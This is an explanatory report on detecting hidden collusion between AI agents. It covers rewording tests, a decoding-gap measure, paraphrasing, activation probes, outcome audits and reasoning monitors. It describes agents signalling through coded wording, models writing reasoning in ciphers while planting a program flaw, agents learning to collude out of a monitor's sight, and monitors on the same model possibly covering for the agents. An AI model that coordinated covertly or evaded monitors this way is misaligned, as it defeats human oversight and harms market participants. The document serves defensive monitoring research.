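1. Take the recorded prompt that the partner received, including the sender's latest message.
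2. Have another model reword that message without changing its meaning.
3. Run the partner several times on each version and record its actions.
4. Do the same with a substitute, a fresh copy of the same model that has the partner's role and the public history but none of its private instructions or notes.
5. Subtract the change in the substitute's behaviour from the change in the partner's.

If *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the shares of replies in which an agent takes action *a* before and after the rewording, the change in its behaviour is

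½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|.

Suppose the partner keeps its price in all five replies to the original message, but after the rewording keeps it in two replies and lowers it in three. The change is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the substitute keeps its price in three of five replies to both versions, its change is zero and the score is 0.6. Because replies also vary by chance, Denamganaï ran each agent twice on the original message and subtracted the difference between those two sets of replies.

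He tried the test in a smaller version of the auction that Agrawal and colleagues used, with three sellers and three buyers trading for ten hours. In four of the five conditions, two sellers were partners who shared a reward for their combined profit. One partner sent short scripted remarks about the market. In some markets, the wording of these remarks was also a code for whether the other partner should keep or lower its price. A separate language model read all the sellers' messages in each market and judged whether the sellers were colluding.

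| Condition | Score | 95% interval | Markets the message reader flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention, when they agreed | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
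| Code and stated intention, when they conflicted | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | (same ten markets) |

The scores separate the markets with a code from those without one, even when the partner does not obey the code consistently. When the code conflicted with the sender's stated intention, the partner followed the code in only 25 of 44 hours, but the score was still above 0.5.

The message reader did much worse and never named the two partners. Given only the sender's messages, it answered "no" for all 50 markets, even those where the sender openly stated its intention. Given everyone's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets that Denamganaï labels as free of collusion. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because the label means only that he had not told any agent to collude. The sellers in these markets openly discussed price floors, which a rule restricting contact between rivals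 would forbid.

The test missed partners that colluded through a shared reward alone, because there was no code to find. It also cannot detect codes that depend on a message's meaning, since the rewording preserves that meaning. It relies on the agents not expecting it, and a substitute built on the same model might share the partner's convention. The results come from one model in one simulated market, with a code that the researcher supplied. They show that the test can detect a partner following a code, but not how often agents would invent one.

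The amount of computation required also limits the test. Denamganaï ran the models 46 times for each message he examined, including runs for his checks, so an operator would probably use the test only on pairs of agents that already look suspicious.

A high score doesn't prove harm either, because agents that have worked together for a long time might develop a harmless shorthand that a newcomer can't follow. The operator should find out how the wording changes the partner's behavior and whether that change harms anyone outside the pair.

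### Measuring what an overseer can decode

Anwar and colleagues measure how much more useful a message is to its receiver than to an overseer of similar ability who doesn't know the code. The operator chooses a task with known answers, and both attempt it with and without the message. If the message raises the receiver's accuracy by *R* and the overseer's by *S*, the gap is

1 − *S*/*R*.

A gap of zero means the overseer gains as much from the message as the receiver does, and a gap of one means the overseer gains nothing.

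In one experiment, a model learned to use private codewords while tracking a series of coin flips. Its written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and that of an overseer with half of the codewords by 37 points. The gap, which is the share of the model's gain that the overseer missed, was therefore 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. For an overseer with none of the codewords, the gap was 0.92, so that overseer gained only about 4 points.

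The method works only if the operator can intercept a message, replay it to both models and let them respond in a test environment where their actions have no real consequences. The hidden information must also affect the receiver's behaviour during the test, so the method would miss a message that the receiver acts on only weeks later.

The result can depend on the choice of task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some written reasoning but left the numbers readable. An overseer could still use the reasoning to answer the original questions, so the gap was close to zero. When the task was to find remarks about being evaluated, the gap rose sharply because those remarks were in the scrambled words. An operator worried about price-fixing should therefore test whether a message helps to predict a rival's next price, and run separate tasks for other threats.

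A large gap can also mean that the overseer is less capable than the receiver. Comparing several overseers helps, since a gap that persists with the strongest is better evidence of a code. But Anwar and colleagues tested the measure only on models communicating with themselves through their own reasoning. Denamganaï adds that a message can contain a code that no partner acts on. The gap might then reveal something about the sender, but it wouldn't show that the receiver colluded.

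### Rewriting messages

An operator can test for a hidden code by rewording every message between two agents and checking whether they do worse together. The operator should do the same with a pair known to be honest, because rewording can also hurt performance by removing legitimate detail. Suppose the suspected pair's joint profit falls by $100 after rewording and the honest pair's falls by $60. Only the $40 difference suggests a code, and the operator would need to repeat the test many times to rule out chance.

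According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic uses a related test to check whether a model has learned to encode its reasoning during training. Anthropic has another model reword the reasoning, then trains two copies of an earlier version of the model, one on the original text and one on the reworded text. If the copy trained on the original performs better, the original may have contained hidden information.

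Anwar and colleagues argue that either result is hard to interpret. The test can miss hidden information because some codes survive rewording and because the copy may not learn to use a code that is present. It can also raise a false alarm if rewording drops an ordinary step in the reasoning.

Rewriting can serve as a defence as well as a test. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), whose work Denamganaï summarises, found that rewriting limited the codes they built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a message of around 500 words could carry about 9 bits, which is enough to convey a price and as much as the three-field form in the previous section can carry. Denamganaï also cites later work in which researchers optimised a code to survive rewriting, and a single hidden bit did so more than 90% of the time.

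A rewriter can reduce the decoding gap either by helping the overseer understand more or by leaving less for the receiver to use. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to help the overseer, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it if the receiver's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap while keeping the text useful to the receiver, which an ordinary rewriter did not do. The result is promising for operators who want agents to keep working together, but it comes from the coin-flip task, where the code had only four words.

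### Reading internal states

When a language model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns from labelled examples to recognise patterns in these activations. Because a probe doesn't rely on what an agent writes, it could detect collusion that leaves no trace in the agents' messages.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committees of four agents that voted between two options. In half the runs, two agents had instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. The probe gives each agent a score, and the monitor combines the scores. One method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.5, which suggests a colluding pair, while 1.5, 1.4, 1.4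 and 1.3 give only 0.1. This method works best if the monitor knows how many agents might be colluding.

The researchers then applied the probes to a card game in which one agent secretly signalled to another. The best method for each of four models achieved an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs, even with examples to learn from. However, different methods worked best in different tasks, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to choose for a new task.

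Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a more serious problem. In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused it, the method of Rose and colleagues could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another published method, which looks for agents whose internal states differ from normal, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

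Mohsin and Rahman raised a probe's AUROC to 1.00 by including refusers in its training, but it fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model processed. A probe that mainly detects instructions is of limited use to an operator who can already read those instructions in its records. It might also miss agents that start colluding without being told to, as in the July 2026 incident. Rose and colleagues' probes were only partly successful at detecting collusion that nobody had instructed.

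Two other experiments suggest that probes can detect more than the presence of an instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each decide whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, even with the instruction removed. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of honest discussions, the probe caught 45% of attempts to collude. If one discussion in a hundred were collusive, about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

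In the other experiment, Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents the goal of colluding through training, so that no prompt mentioned it. Probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. This is encouraging, though Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probes may have detected some trace of the training other than this goal.

A monitor that checks agents continuously also has to control false alarms. If it ran a separate test with a 1% false-alarm rate after each of 50 rounds, an honest group would have about a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a method in which the monitor turns each round's evidence into a number that averages no more than 1 for honest agents, then multiplies it by the numbers from earlier rounds. If the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 100, the chance of ever flagging an honest group is at most 1%, however long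 the monitor runs. Five rounds with a value of 3 would trigger an alarm, because their product is 243.

Guaranteeing a probe's false-alarm rate depends on knowing how honest agents score. Mohsin and Rahman found that when a threshold was set on one group of prompts, the guarantee no longer held once the prompts were reworded. They also cite a study in which a probe with a fixed threshold caught fewer colluders when they were told about it. Operators should recalibrate a probe whenever they change the agents' instructions.

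### Auditing outcomes

An operator can also look for collusion without examining communication, by comparing the agents' results with what independent agents would have achieved. According to Rose and colleagues, the Colosseum framework measures collusion by regret, which generally means how far a result falls short of the best one available. This approach could reveal collusion that works through a shared reward, which Denamganaï's test and message readers both failed to identify.

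Suppose an operator runs a simulated market 20 times with the usual agents and 20 times with agents that can't communicate. Prices average $94 with the usual agents and $90 with the others, with a standard deviation of $3 in each group. The standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2/20), or about $0.95, so a $4 difference is very unlikely to be chance. For a $1 difference to be significant at roughly the 5% level, the operator would need about 72 runs of each kind.

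Comparing agents that can communicate with agents that can't will understate collusion if the second group also keeps prices high. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out that nobody knows exactly how demand responds to price in real markets, so nobody can measure how far profits exceed the competitive level. A simulation avoids this problem, but agents may behave differently in it.

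Outcome audits also detect collusion late. In the committee experiment, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' preferred option reached an AUROC of 0.990, according to Mohsin and Rahman, but it could detect nothing before the vote. That delay matters more for an attack on another company's systems than for prices that an operator can correct.

### Monitors of written reasoning

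Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can reveal a plan that the agent never mentions to anyone else. Mohsin and Rahman found that in 57% of attempts to collude, no colluder argued publicly for the preferred option before the vote, so a monitor of public messages had little to find.

The 2026 evidence on these monitors is mixed. OpenAI believes such monitoring would have given early warning of the July attack. However, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that researchers could steer pricing agents towards strong collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not tell the difference from the agents' reasoning.

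These findings may reflect different kinds of behaviour. Agents planning an attack over several days have to write down tasks and results, while an agent can keep a price high without explaining why. The pricing researchers also steered their agents deliberately, so ordinary agents' reasoning may be easier to interpret. Neither finding gives a general accuracy rate, and reasoning that looks innocent is weak evidence of innocence.

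Strange reasoning does not prove collusion either. Anwar and colleagues note that odd word choices can be a harmless result of training, while hidden information can look entirely normal. Their decoding gap is a better check. It measures how much more an agent's reasoning helps the agent than it helps a capable overseer. A large gap means the overseer is missing something important.

### Penalising agents for what a monitor finds

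Training that penalises agents whenever a monitor detects collusion rewards them for escaping detection as well as for behaving honestly. Suppose agents collude in 100 test runs and the monitor catches 90. After training, they stop colluding in 45 of those 90 runs and collude undetected in the other 45. Collusion has fallen from 100 runs to 55, but the monitor now detects none of it.

Mohsin and Rahman cite experiments in which agents began to collude secretly while training against an overseer, though no one had asked them to. Rose and colleagues cite evidence that monitoring of written reasoning becomes fragile when training puts pressure on it.

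A loan experiment shows how hidden signalling can grow with training. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and predict decisions from its own summaries. Nationality determined the decisions in the training data, but the researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality explicitly. The model learned to write more negatively about applicants of one nationality. An overseer could predict the decisions from this tone as well as the model could, so the decoding gap was not positive. In the original experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), the model trained for much longer and developed a private code that the overseer could not read.

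An operator can still use a monitor's findings to stop a task, restart agents or begin an investigation. If it also uses them in training, it should keep at least one different test out of training and compare the results. A fall in alarms from the monitor used in training is weak evidence of less collusion if the separate test still detects it. The same precaution applies if developers use the decoding gap itself to train models to keep their reasoning readable, as Anwar and colleagues suggest they could.

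### Monitors built on the same model

A monitor built on the same model as the agents may be better at reading their messages. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while planting a secret flaw in a program. Overseers based on GPT-4.1 were better at finding the secret input that would trigger the flaw than those based on GPT-5, a newer model. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share patterns that help them decode each other's text, though GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the result.

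Those shared habits weaken Denamganaï's test. If the substitute understands the partner's code because both are copies of one model, it will react to the wording too, and the score will fall towards zero. Denamganaï suggests repeating the test with a substitute from another company. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, the agents may share a convention through their common model. The operator should check this on honest agents first, because models may also differ in how they react to harmless changes in wording.

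A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents might cooperate with them instead of reporting what it finds, much as a bribed monitor would. An operator can reduce this risk by using monitors from two model families, testing both with planted examples of collusion, and having a person review cases where they disagree.

### When the agents belong to different companies

Reid and colleagues list hidden coordination to evade monitoring as one of the failures that can affect systems of several agents. Which of these tests a company can use depends on its access to the agents. A company that runs all the agents itself can save their prompts and rerun them, but it can't use probes unless it also has access to the models' internal states. Many companies that rent models over the internet don't have this access.

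In a shared marketplace, the rules could require each company to save its agents' prompts and let an independent monitor rerun the agents when prices look suspicious. The prompts may contain competitively sensitive information, so the monitor should report only its findings to the other companies. On the open internet, a company can test how its own agent reacts to messages but usually has to judge other companies' agents by what they do.
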